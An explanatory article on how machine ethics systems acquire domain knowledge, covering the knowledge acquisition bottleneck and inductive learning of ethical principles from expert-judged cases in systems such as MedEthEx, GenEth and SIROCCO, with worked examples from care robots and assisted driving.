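# Learning domain knowledge from data in machine ethics systems

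## What an ethical reasoning system must know, and why experts cannot write it all

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. Researchers in it build software and robots that weigh ethical considerations when they choose an action or advise a person on one. The field is about two decades old and still fairly small. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight research databases for systems that had been built, or at least described in enough detail to build. They ended up with 49 papers and 48 machines, including an adviser for medical staff, a controller for aircraft, and a program that finds past rulings for engineers with an ethical problem.

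A machine can have ethical effects without representing ethical principles. A cash machine must handle customers' money honestly, but its programmers achieved this by making it count correctly, without giving it any representation of honesty. The philosopher James Moor classed such devices as implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys only explicit agents. How well such an agent performs depends heavily on what its representation contains, and people must either write that content or find a way for the machine to learn it.

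### What a care robot must know

Suppose a robot in a nursing home reminds a resident to take her medicine, and she refuses. The robot can do nothing, remind her again later, or alert a nurse. Similar systems already exist. The builders of one demonstration robot wrote in Scientific American that it uses an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient about a medication. AZoRobotics, a trade news site, described a robot that might insist that a patient take an essential medicine, or report the refusal to a human overseer. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) reports that ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, can keep track of its user's medications and notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell.

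To choose among its options, the robot needs domain knowledge, which here means everything a system must know about its field of use. This consists of factual knowledge about what is the case and what actions cause, and normative knowledge about what one ought to do.

| What the robot must know | In the example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | The dose was due at noon, it is now two o'clock, and she has refused twice | Factual |
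| Effects of its actions | What a missed dose does and how quickly; whether a second reminder tends to work; what happens after an alert | Factual |
| Ethically relevant features and their degrees | Harm, benefit and respect for her choice, and how much of each an action involves | Normative as to which features count, mostly factual as to their degree |
| Duties | Prevent harm; respect her decisions | Normative |
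| Priorities among duties | How much harm it takes to justify going over her head | Normative |
| Exceptions | Her doctor told her to skip today's dose; a fever has left her confused | Normative, though the robot also needs the facts that trigger them |

An ethically relevant feature is a property of an action that counts for or against it. A person can supply the degree of at least one such feature, harm, as plain data. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe EthEl, a 2008 system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that oversees patients' medication. Its human overseer enters, among other things, when the patient should take the medicine, the maximum harm that could follow from not taking it, and how many hours the harm would take to reach that maximum. Suppose the overseer of the care robot enters noon and eight hours, and harm grows evenly. The patient's refusal will then have led to a quarter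 of the maximum harm by two o'clock and three quarters by six. The program can calculate this without any knowledge of ethics, but it cannot work out from the result when it should call the nurse.

Respect for her choice is harder to quantify, because it can't be measured with a clock. Any number the overseer enters depends on whether an alert to a nurse is a slight intrusion or a serious one, which is partly a moral judgment. That row of the table therefore mixes factual and normative knowledge.

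Medicine at least has a ready list of duties. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles of biomedical ethics, which require carers to respect patients' autonomy, promote their well-being, avoid harming them and treat them fairly. Each is a prima facie duty, which means it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. When the resident refuses her medicine, respect for her autonomy favours leaving her alone and concern for her well-being favours the alert, but the list does not determine which duty is weightier.

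Designers have tried different ways of settling conflicts between duties. ETHAN, a system for aircraft, ranks its principles strictly: do not harm people, then do not harm animals, then do not damage the aircraft, then do not damage property. When air regulations conflict, it develops the course of action that violates this ranking least. A strict ranking would not suit the care robot. If preventing harm always came first, the robot would call a nurse over a refused vitamin pill, and if autonomy always came first, it would call nobody over refused insulin. The priority has to depend on how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. W.D., an early program by the Andersons and a colleague, allowed for this by using weights. Its user gave each possible action a value for how far it satisfied or violated each duty, and the program picked the action with the highest weighted sum. Such weights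 still need a source, and Zhong and colleagues report that in W.D. the relation between the duties was a hypothesis based on intuitions about different situations.

An ethical reasoning system must also know the exceptions to its rules. In work on automated vehicles, Thornton and colleagues made the force of a traffic rule depend on the vehicle's role, so that an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light. A care home has its own exceptions, and nobody keeps a full list of them.

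### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The difficulty of filling such a table is older than machine ethics. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a particular area of expertise to solving problems. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) counts acquiring this knowledge among the important problems in designing them. Usually, a specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed or tested human experts and condensed what they understood into rules or probabilities. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a text on getting such knowledge from data instead, groups the difficulties of this procedure under the name "knowledge bottleneck". The cost and difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into a system by hand is also commonly called the knowledge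 acquisition bottleneck.

One of those difficulties is that many tasks have no expert to interview, because no human has ever had the chance to do them. This is partly true of the care robot's task. An experienced nurse knows what a nurse should do about a refusal. It is less clear whether a machine should do the same, since a resident may react differently to the device on her table reporting her to the staff than to a nurse mentioning the refusal to a colleague. Zhong and colleagues list this among the field's open questions. Nearly all the guidance in use describes how people behave or ought to behave, and Asimov's three laws, which come from fiction, are one of the few sets of principles written for robots.

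Where experts do exist, they disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that specialists in normative ethics are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental issues, and that some critics dispute whether they have any special expertise at all. Experts also disagree in other fields that have used expert systems, but there the builder can often wait and see who was right. Disagreement varies a good deal between domains. Biomedical ethics has more consensus than most, which probably explains why so much work in machine ethics is medical. In domains with less settled guidance, such as driving and aviation, researchers sometimes write the rules themselves, which gets a system built but leaves the programmer acting as the ethics expert.

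Experts may also be unable to say what they know. A nurse can see at once that a particular refusal calls for an alert and still be unable to state a rule that covers it. Zhong and colleagues offer indirect support when they list, among challenges that have persisted since 2006, that nobody fully understands how humans reach ethical decisions and that culture and belief seem to influence the process. If experts cannot inspect the principle behind a judgment, interviewing them will not reveal it. But they may well be able to judge individual cases, and some researchers have made use of that. The program GenEth, for instance, derives principles from cases that ethicists have already decided.

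Even if experts agreed and could state their rules, they would still have to foresee the cases. A rule that a machine follows strictly needs an amendment for every exception, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that this makes the rule extremely long. For example, "Alert the nurse if a resident refuses a prescribed medicine" would need exceptions for cases such as when the harm is slight, the doctor has suspended the dose, or the resident has already taken it with her daughter. Ranking or weighting the rules resolves conflicts between them, but this helps only if the designers thought of all the relevant rules beforehand. Systems that judge actions by their consequences also require foresight, because their designers need to know what an action will lead to, and in real situations that is often unclear in advance.

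Some research avoids the bottleneck by leaving the required values unspecified. Lindner and colleagues analysed whether whole plans of action are morally permissible. They assumed a function that gives every action and fact a utility, but did not define where the utilities come from. Limarga and colleagues also left open how to define the goodness values that their method aggregates. This is reasonable for a paper about logic, but a care home that bought such a system would have to supply the values itself.

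Manual work continues even after the system is finished. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the machines they reviewed processed their input automatically. With the rest, a user had to prepare each case before the program could handle it. For the care robot, a member of staff would have to type in that the resident seems lucid today, which defeats much of the purpose of having the robot there.

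### Writing the knowledge in, learning it, or both

Researchers commonly sort ethical machines by a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down system, people translate an ethical theory or a set of rules into a form the machine can apply. A bottom-up system learns from examples of how people behave or judge. A hybrid system combines the two.

A home-service robot by Van Dang and colleagues shows how much designers must write in the top-down approach. When someone orders food, the robot consults a table of information about the family and their healthcare. It scores the consequences of each possible response from −5 to 5 under each of Asimov's laws and adds up the scores. The designers had to provide for both the table, which is factual knowledge, and the scoring scheme, which is largely normative, before the robot could take orders. A bottom-up version of the care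 robot would instead fit a model to thousands of past refusals, each with a note of what the nurse thought right. A hybrid version might take the four biomedical principles as given and learn from judged cases (situations together with a verdict on what to do) when one principle outweighs another.

Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that people rarely set out their knowledge in detail for concrete cases, so the designers of a top-down system must interpret that knowledge before encoding it, and may lose or distort some of it. But the finished system behaves predictably. A bottom-up system can give an answer in a situation that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may have learned the wrong rule, and with a neural network it is hard to see which rule it learned.

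Zhong and colleagues tabulated the papers in their survey to compare the kind of guidance each system uses with the kind of system it is. About 70% of the work that draws on rules or on assessing consequences is top-down, and about 80% of the work that draws on datasets or examples is bottom-up. Work that draws on virtues is rare and is split about equally between the two.

These percentages need care because the survey covers a representative selection of papers, not all of them, and describes its own sorting as partly subjective. For example, SIROCCO is a program that helps engineers by retrieving past cases and the relevant parts of their ethics code. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as top-down, while Zhong and colleagues classify it as bottom-up. The second figure is also close to true by definition, because learning from examples is what makes a system bottom-up. The remainder of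 the first figure is perhaps more interesting, because in roughly three papers out of ten, researchers began with rules or consequences and still used learning for at least part of the job.

According to the survey, designers of systems that reason by formal logic must encode all the relevant information in a formal representation. When the survey was written (it was submitted in July 2024 and published in March 2025), they could do this only by hand. The need for manual encoding helps explain the survey's finding that nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation. Many of these systems exist only as a formal description, or as a partial implementation that nobody can run on realistic cases.

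### Checking a fact and checking a norm

Learning from data is the obvious response to the bottleneck, and how much it helps depends on which kind of knowledge the machine is learning.

Suppose the care robot uses the same algorithm to learn two things from a nursing home's records: how fast a resident's blood pressure rises after a missed tablet, and when an alert is the right response. Staff can check the blood pressure predictions against later readings from a cuff. They could detect a wrong prediction this way even if every training record contained the same mistake. No instrument can measure whether an alert is the right response. Staff can compare the robot's verdicts with those of the nurses in other cases or with those of other people, or argue about whether a verdict is justified.

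Tolmeijer and colleagues make the same contrast with pictures of animals. Whether a photograph shows a giraffe is an objective matter, so a tester can check whether a program has labelled it correctly. Whether there are objective moral values is controversial, and even philosophers who believe in them accept that finding out what is permissible is a different order of problem from recognising a giraffe. The other standards a tester might use all have known weaknesses. Public opinion once accepted slavery across much of the world, and today it is divided within whole countries over euthanasia. Ethicists disagree with one another. The law does not forbid most lies, but people would be outraged by a "moral" machine that lied to them constantly.

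Argument can partly do for ethical verdicts what measurement does for facts. If the robot calls a nurse for one resident but not for another, and no relevant difference between them explains it, at least one of the two verdicts has to change, though consistency alone does not show which. Argument can also reveal that a verdict rests on a false belief, such as the belief that a missed dose of this drug is dangerous. The dispute then becomes factual, and the cuff is useful again.

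The distinction is easy to miss because which actions people judge to be right is itself a question of fact. Researchers can measure how often Delphi, a language model that learned from the public's moral judgments, agrees with the people who made them. A high score means that the model predicts those people's judgments well, whether or not the judgments are right.

Formal proof has a similar limit. Dennis and colleagues verified the program of a robot meant to keep a person from falling into a hole. They proved that the program selects an action after which it predicts the person will fall only if it predicts the same for every other available action. This is a strong guarantee about the program, but it does not show that the robot's predictions are accurate, which is a factual question, or that this was the right property to require, which is a normative one.

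Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against overstating these difficulties. Extreme dilemmas are very rare in ordinary life, and in many domains lay people and experts largely agree on what decent conduct is, so a machine that handles only mundane cases has a usable standard. For the care robot, this is true of the clearest cases. Hardly anyone would call a nurse over a refused vitamin pill or stay silent about refused insulin. But two good nurses might differ on the refusals in between, and collecting more nurses' verdicts on those would mainly show more exactly how nurses are divided.

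## Learning a decision principle from cases judged by experts

Since the mid-2000s, some machine ethics researchers have collected experts' verdicts on a few cases instead of stating rules. A program then searches for a principle (a general rule about which of two actions is ethically preferable) that agrees with all the verdicts. Researchers have mostly used inductive logic programming (ILP) for this search.

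### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a type of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules. The program receives positive examples, for which the rules must hold; negative examples, for which they must not; and background knowledge, made up of known facts and rules. It then searches for new rules that fit. The rules are complete if they cover every positive example, and consistent if they cover no negative example.

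Suppose a program has to learn which nurse the care robot should alert. The background facts are that Ada works on the second floor, Carl works on the third, and Bea, a resident, lives on the second. Alerting Ada about Bea is a positive example and alerting Carl about Bea is a negative one. This rule fits both:

`alert(N, R) if works_on(N, F) and lives_on(R, F)`

The letters stand for any nurse, resident and floor, so the rule also applies to people who are not in the examples. The rule "Always alert Ada" would fit the two examples equally well. Researchers exclude such rules by specifying in advance which conditions a rule may contain, or by adding examples that contradict the unwanted rules.

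Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ILP suits ethics because it can learn from few examples and because people can read the rules it produces. Experts' verdicts are hard to collect, so a method that needed thousands of them would bring back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in another form. Readable rules matter because someone should be able to check them before a machine acts on them. The paper cites an experiment in which participants could not learn a concept from the data themselves, but applied it correctly once they had the definition an ILP program had produced.

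### MedEthEx

The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, but advised people to rely on intuition when the duties conflict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that people could then rationalise doing whatever they felt like. Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics also lack a way to resolve such conflicts, and the three researchers built a program called MedEthEx to provide one for a single type of dilemma.

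In this dilemma, a health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult patient, who has refused it. She can accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind. The choice is difficult because his decision may not be fully autonomous. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation and is not driven by outside pressure or by something like pain, medication or an irrational fear.

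MedEthEx uses three duties and leaves out justice. Scores for avoiding harm range from −2, for an action that will probably lead to severe harm the worker could have prevented, to +2, for one that will probably prevent severe harm. Benefit to the patient's quality of life has a similar scale. On respect for autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, accepting a decision the worker believes is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting one she believes is fully autonomous scores +2. With three possible levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

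The researchers trained the program on four of these cases. They based the verdicts on the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the ethicist on their own team. The last three columns of the table give the better action's score minus the other action's score, so a positive number means the duty favours the better action.

| Training case | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
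|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
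| 4. A patient refuses simple surgery for a large growth on his face, and his doctor thinks depression is the reason | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs and produces four negative examples. From these eight examples the program learned a principle with four clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of the following is true:

- It is better by at least 3 on autonomy.
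- It is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It is better by at least 1 on harm, and worse by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is better by at least 3 on benefit, and worse by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Under these clauses, the worker in this dilemma should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive him of a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept it. Nobody on the team wrote that rule down beforehand, and a nurse could read it and say whether she agrees.

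### Why the program does not use weights

W.D., the earlier program that gave each duty a weight and added up the scores, would seem to be a simpler solution. The designers could keep the weighted sum and use the judged cases to find the weights. Anderson and colleagues rejected this because they found that linear weights cannot express the relationships between the duties. (Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum, but this contradicts the account its builders give.)

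The first and third training cases are enough to show the problem. In the cancer case, trying again is better by 2 on both harm and benefit, and worse by 2 on autonomy. The experts think the doctor should try again, so harm and benefit together must outweigh autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again is better by 4 on both harm and benefit, and worse by 3 on autonomy. Since the advantages have doubled and the disadvantage has grown by only half, any weighted sum that scores trying again higher in the cancer case must score it higher by a wider margin in the antibiotic case. But there the experts think the doctor should accept the refusal. Only a negative weight on autonomy would avoid this, and it would make disrespect for autonomy count in an action's favour.

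This depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 5 instead of 2, then by our own calculation weights of 1 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy would give the experts' answer in all four cases. So the four cases rule out weights only on the scale that the researchers chose. But to pick 5, a designer would already have to know how much more a fully autonomous refusal matters than a doubtful one, which is a large part of what the program was supposed to learn.

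Anderson and colleagues thought their learned principle supported Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, because it justifies trying again to prevent any harm but only to secure a large benefit. Yet the same weights, which treat harm and benefit equally, also fit the training cases. Suppose a patient's doubtful refusal risks some harm but costs him no benefit. The worker should try again under the learned principle, but accept the refusal under the weighted sum. No training case is like this, since the cancer patient both risks harm and stands to lose a benefit. The program produced a clause about harm alone because, as the paper acknowledges, its algorithm favours clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. The paper counts the other 14 cases as covered by the principle, but it describes experts' verdicts for only four. Avoiding harm may well be the stronger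 duty, but these four verdicts do not establish that.

### GenEth

MedEthEx uses duties and scales that its designers fixed in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that starts with neither and builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson used the program to produce principles in four domains.

For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features and gives each action a whole number for each feature. A positive number indicates how far the feature is present, and a negative number how far it is absent. The ethicist also enters which action is preferable, and GenEth uses this to infer whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. For example, if respect for autonomy is present in the better action, the program infers a duty to maximise it. If harm is present in the worse action, it infers a duty to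 minimise harm and reverses the sign, so that a higher score always means the action fulfils the duty better.

An action is now a list of scores, one for each duty. Subtracting one action's scores from the other's gives the duty differentials. As in MedEthEx, subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's gives a positive case, and the reverse gives a negative one. A principle consists of one or more clauses (disjuncts), each of which sets a lower bound for every differential. An action is preferable if its differentials meet all the bounds in at least one clause. A lower bound of −1 on autonomy, for example, means the action may score at most 1 lower than its alternative on that duty.

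The list of features can grow when verdicts conflict. An ethicist might enter two refusals in a nursing home with identical scores but want the robot to alert the nurse in only one. GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a way the scores do not show. The ethicist may then add a feature, such as whether the resident was confused, or widen a scale because the harm was much worse in one case. An interviewer can easily miss such distinctions without asking the expert to compare the two cases.

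### A worked example from driving

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the algorithm on a dilemma about assisted driving. A driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car's computer must either take control or leave the driver alone. The five features are preventing a collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. There is a duty to maximise each, and the lists of numbers below follow this order.

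**Case 1.** There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another, clear lane. At this point the ethicist has named only the first three features. Taking control has the scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone has the scores (1, −1, 1), so the actions differ only on autonomy. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2).

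The scores so far range from −1 to 1, so a differential can range from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the most general principle, which sets every lower bound to the minimum, here (−2, −2, −2). This principle accepts any action over any other, which the paper interprets as treating all actions as equally preferable. The program then raises the bounds until the principle no longer accepts the negative case. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough, so the first learned principle is that the autonomy differential must be at least −1.

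**Case 2.** The driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the computer to take control. The positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The principle from Case 1 wrongly rejects the positive case, because taking control is worse by 2 on autonomy, and wrongly accepts the negative case.

GenEth starts again from the most general principle. It raises the bounds on lane and autonomy to −1, which excludes both negative cases but also the positive Case 2. It therefore adds a second clause, again starting at the lowest bounds, and raises these until the clause covers Case 2 but neither negative case. In the resulting principle, an action is preferable if lane and autonomy are both at least −1, or if lane is at least 1.

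In Case 3, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital. The ethicist adds the last two features, speed limit and harm to people, and prefers to leave the driver alone. The positive case is (0, 0, 2, −2, 2). The principle already accepts it and rejects its negative, so it stays the same.

**Case 4.** A bale of hay is in the lane, the driver cannot change lanes, and if the car brakes suddenly, a vehicle close behind will run into it. The driver, who is alone, starts to brake. The ethicist thinks the computer should take control. Taking control scores (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2), and leaving the driver alone scores (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2). These scores require wider scales for collision and harm, whose differentials can now range from −4 to 4. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives the positive case (1, 0, −2, 0, 4).

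The old principle fails here too. Leaving the driver alone passes its first clause, even though this is worse by 4 on harm. GenEth adds a bound of −3 on harm to that clause, and creates a third clause to cover the positive case. An action is now preferable if one of these is true:

- lane is at least 1
- lane and autonomy are at least −1, and harm is at least −3
- collision is at least 1

After four cases, then, the principle can still accept an action that is worse by 3 on harm to people, because no case has yet ruled that out. Two further cases tighten it. In Case 5, the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and in Case 6, the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The ethicist thinks the computer should take control in both. The principle that GenEth learned from all six cases has five clauses:

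1. Lane is at least 1.
2. Collision is at least 1.
3. Harm is at least 1.
4. Speed limit is at least 1, and harm is at least −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm are all at least −1.

Parts of the principle are quite sensible. The fourth clause, for example, lets the computer take over from a speeding driver unless doing so would put a person at much greater risk, as it would on the way to the hospital. The principle is complete and consistent for the six cases. Each clause can also be traced to a judged case, so a user who asks why the computer took control can see both. Anderson and Anderson regard this as one of the main advantages of ILP over statistical methods.

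### Where the six-case principle breaks

The principle's clauses can contradict one another in cases other than the six. Suppose action A would prevent a scrape to the car and action B would prevent a severe injury to a cyclist. A is better than B by 1 on collision and worse by 4 on harm to people, so A is preferable under the second clause but B is preferable under the third.

By our calculation, which is not in the paper, the principle prefers each action to the other in 12,995 of the 18,225 possible profiles, or about 71%. There are 18,225 because the differentials for collision, speed limit and harm can each take nine values, and those for lane and autonomy can each take five. Many of these profiles may never occur on a road.

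One could read a two-way result as a tie, as Anderson and Anderson do for the program's starting principle, which is the most general one. The computer would then rate the scrape and the severe injury as equally bad, which is hardly better than a contradiction.

Ties of this kind also cause problems when ranking three or more actions. Suppose three actions differ only in their scores for preventing a collision and preventing harm to people. A scores −1 and −2, B scores −2 and 2, and C scores 2 and 1. The principle accepts A over B because A is better on collision, and accepts B over C because B is better on harm. But A is worse than C on both counts, and the principle rightly does not accept A over C. Anderson and Anderson intend systems to use a principle to sort their possible actions and carry out the best. A sorting program that checked only neighbouring actions could leave these three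 in the order A, B, C, and the car would carry out A.

This happens because the program begins by accepting everything and withdraws only what the negative cases rule out. In this example, the only negative cases are mirror images of the six positive ones. None of them involves an action that is better for the car and much worse for a person, so the program has no reason to add a condition about harm to the clause about collisions. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. If an ethicist entered the cyclist case, the program would have to revise the second clause.

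But the ethicist has to think of the cyclist first. GenEth has a help function that suggests what type of case might refine the principle further. A program can also find every two-way preference by testing each profile in both directions. In the driving example this yields 6,497 separate conflicts, too many to put to an ethicist one at a time. A designer could present a varied sample of them, or have the system pass any such case to a person.

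MedEthEx does not have this problem within its own dilemma. Its principle favours exactly one action in each of the 18 cases, partly because the dilemma is so narrow: respect for autonomy always favours accepting the refusal, while harm and benefit never do. Adding features that can favour either action quickly produces more combinations than an ethicist can judge.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing if people can tell its conversation from a human's. In the ethical version, a machine and ethicists respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs.

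The test had 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper's wording suggests 28 questions per domain, but its total of 140 answers from five ethicists implies 28 altogether.) The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

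This is good evidence that the ethicists agreed with one another about most of these dilemmas, which the approach requires, but weaker evidence that the principles give the right answers in new cases. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and a complete and consistent principle automatically reproduces its training verdicts. Other ethicists who agree with those answers are confirming the verdicts that somebody entered. In the driving domain, the questions included all six training cases and only two new ones. One concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, and the other was the bale of hay case without the vehicle behind. Neither tests a conflict like the one between the scrape and the cyclist.

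One of the five ethicists was also a member of the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. These figures are still high, though if the questions offered only the two actions in each dilemma, guessing would have produced agreement about half the time.

The most disputed domain was the treatment dilemma that MedEthEx had addressed eight years earlier. Anderson and Anderson point out that designers are less likely to use an autonomous system for such a sensitive matter. That seems fair, but the ethicists disagreed most in the domain where the advice would have been most useful.

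The paper suggests that stating the ethical features more clearly in the questions would improve the result. Perhaps it would, since an ethicist who misreads a question may disagree by accident. However, an ethicist who is told which features matter has less of the reasoning left to do. In ordinary use, much of the difficulty is noticing that the vehicle behind is too close. The test leaves this out, because a person has already turned each dilemma into a list of numbers for the system.

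### Learning rules one conversation at a time

GenEth restarts from the most general principle whenever it receives a new case. This is quick with six cases but less practical for a system meant to keep learning as cases arrive. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) instead uses ILED, an incremental ILP program that revises its current rules with each new set of examples.

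One design applies this approach to customer-service chatbots. A company's code of conduct typically requires honesty and empathy but does not specify which replies are dishonest. The chatbot starts with a few hand-written rules, such as that it is unethical to give a customer incorrect information. A trainer then types in requests and replies, with a verdict on each reply. The system represents its knowledge in answer set programming, a logic language in which a rule can hold by default and have exceptions, so "do X unless Y" does not become a contradiction when Y occurs.

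The worked example begins with a reply that recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight. There is no evidence for this, and the trainer marks the reply as unethical. The program's first rule is that every reply is unethical, since it has no example of an acceptable one yet. The second reply is supported by evidence, and the trainer accepts it. The program then narrows the rule to replies without supporting evidence.

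The third reply warns the customer that she will become fat without the product. It exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it as unethical. Either property could be the reason. The fourth reply exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program can now separate the two properties, and it adds a second rule that answers spreading false beliefs are unethical.

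This shows that a well-chosen contrast can replace many examples, and that much depends on the trainer. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that deliberately evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is wrong. Yet after the fourth exchange, the learned rules do not forbid frightening a customer with claims that are true and well supported. The trainer probably meant to accept an ordinary appeal to emotion, but the same label also covered manipulative appeals. Separating the two would require another label for manipulation, whereas in GenEth the ethicist could have expressed the difference as a matter of degree.

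In this preliminary experiment, the researchers wrote a small set of examples themselves and left testing in real conversations to future work. The experiment shows that the program can learn rules of this form, but not how many conversations a company would have to judge to get good rules.

### Decision trees and other learners

Decision trees, like ILP, can produce readable rules. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether accepting a refusal would cause severe harm, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. A learning algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the examples. *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents* (Azad-Manjiri, 2014) uses C4.5, a well-known algorithm of this type, to learn how Beauchamp and Childress's principles relate to whether an action is moral. The resulting program, like MedEthEx, advises health workers with ethical dilemmas,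 and Azad-Manjiri concludes that it learns well.

Anderson and Anderson compared the two methods on their driving cases and found that the rule from a decision tree was harder to read and covered fewer cases outside the training set than ILP's principle. They count the wider coverage as an advantage of ILP. This is questionable when the principle accepts 15,610 of the 18,225 possible profiles, again by our count. Swapping the two actions turns each profile into its mirror image, so a principle that always preferred exactly one of the two actions in a case would accept only about half of the profiles. Some of the additional coverage consists of the two-way preferences described above, and a rule that gave no preference in those cases would arguably be safer.

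In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues used fuzzy cognitive maps instead of clear-cut clauses to build an advisory system for hospital dilemmas. These maps are networks of concepts that influence one another to varying degrees. They trained the system with machine learning and extracted its input parameters from a set of clinical cases. They still had to turn the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy into something a program can measure, which they describe as difficult.

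### What the experts still supply

With ILP, experts no longer have to state the general rule, say how much weight each duty has, or check by hand that their verdicts are consistent. If two ethicists disagree, a program like GenEth can help them find out whether they see different features in the case, assign different degrees to the same features, or prioritize the features differently. This help may be useful even if no machine ever uses the principle.

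They still have to name the features, give each action a degree for each feature, and decide which action is right. They must also choose the cases, and the cyclist case shows how much can depend on one that nobody chose. The algorithm could use verdicts from nurses or the general public instead of ethicists, but it needs a single verdict for each case. Anderson and Anderson accept this limit and argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect a consensus to emerge in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems, since we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

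The verdicts are probably the easiest part to provide, because an ethicist gives each one only once, while the degrees have to be supplied every time the system is used. MedEthEx got them from an interface that asked the health worker questions about the patient and converted the answers into scores. The builders had to use ethicists' knowledge to write these questions and conversions, so the system still contained some hand-written expertise alongside the learned principle. GenEth leaves the scoring to other parts of the machine, which must also estimate how likely each score is to be correct. In a care robot, those parts would have to work out whether a resident who refuses her medication is confused or merely annoyed before the principle could be applied.

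## Learning which reasons outweigh which from past decisions

The ethicists who trained MedEthEx and GenEth gave verdicts without saying which consideration had decided each case. Judges and ethics boards usually do explain their decisions. If a nurse explains that she called a colleague because a resident was at risk of harm, a program can learn both what she did and that the risk outweighed any reasons against calling. Some researchers have used explained decisions like this as precedents, which are past decisions that constrain later ones.

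### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Early programs that worked with past decisions only helped people find and compare them. They used case-based reasoning, in which a program approaches a new problem by comparing it with stored ones. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006) discusses two such programs in detail, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO.

The program Truth-Teller compared two situations in which someone had to decide whether to tell the truth. People had already encoded the reasons for and against telling it. The program then wrote out which reasons the situations shared and which set them apart. Five professional ethicists graded a sample of these comparisons and found them fairly good, though not as good as ones people had written.

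SIROCCO drew on the published opinions of the National Society of Professional Engineers, a US body whose ethics board rules on dilemmas that engineers send in. The board explains its rulings by citing principles from the society's code. McLaren (2003) argues in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles precisely enough to deduce answers from them, because their wording is too far from concrete facts. But experts who justify a ruling often link a principle to particular facts of the case. Over many rulings, these links show what the principle means in practice. McLaren calls this an extensional definition, because it defines a principle through the cases the principle applies to.

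The user described a new dilemma in a restricted vocabulary, and SIROCCO returned principles and past cases that might be relevant. In *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, McLaren and Ashley tested whether the experts' links improved the results. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately than competing approaches that lacked these links. The links therefore contain useful knowledge, but the test covered only relevance. An engineer would still have to decide what to do when two relevant principles conflicted.

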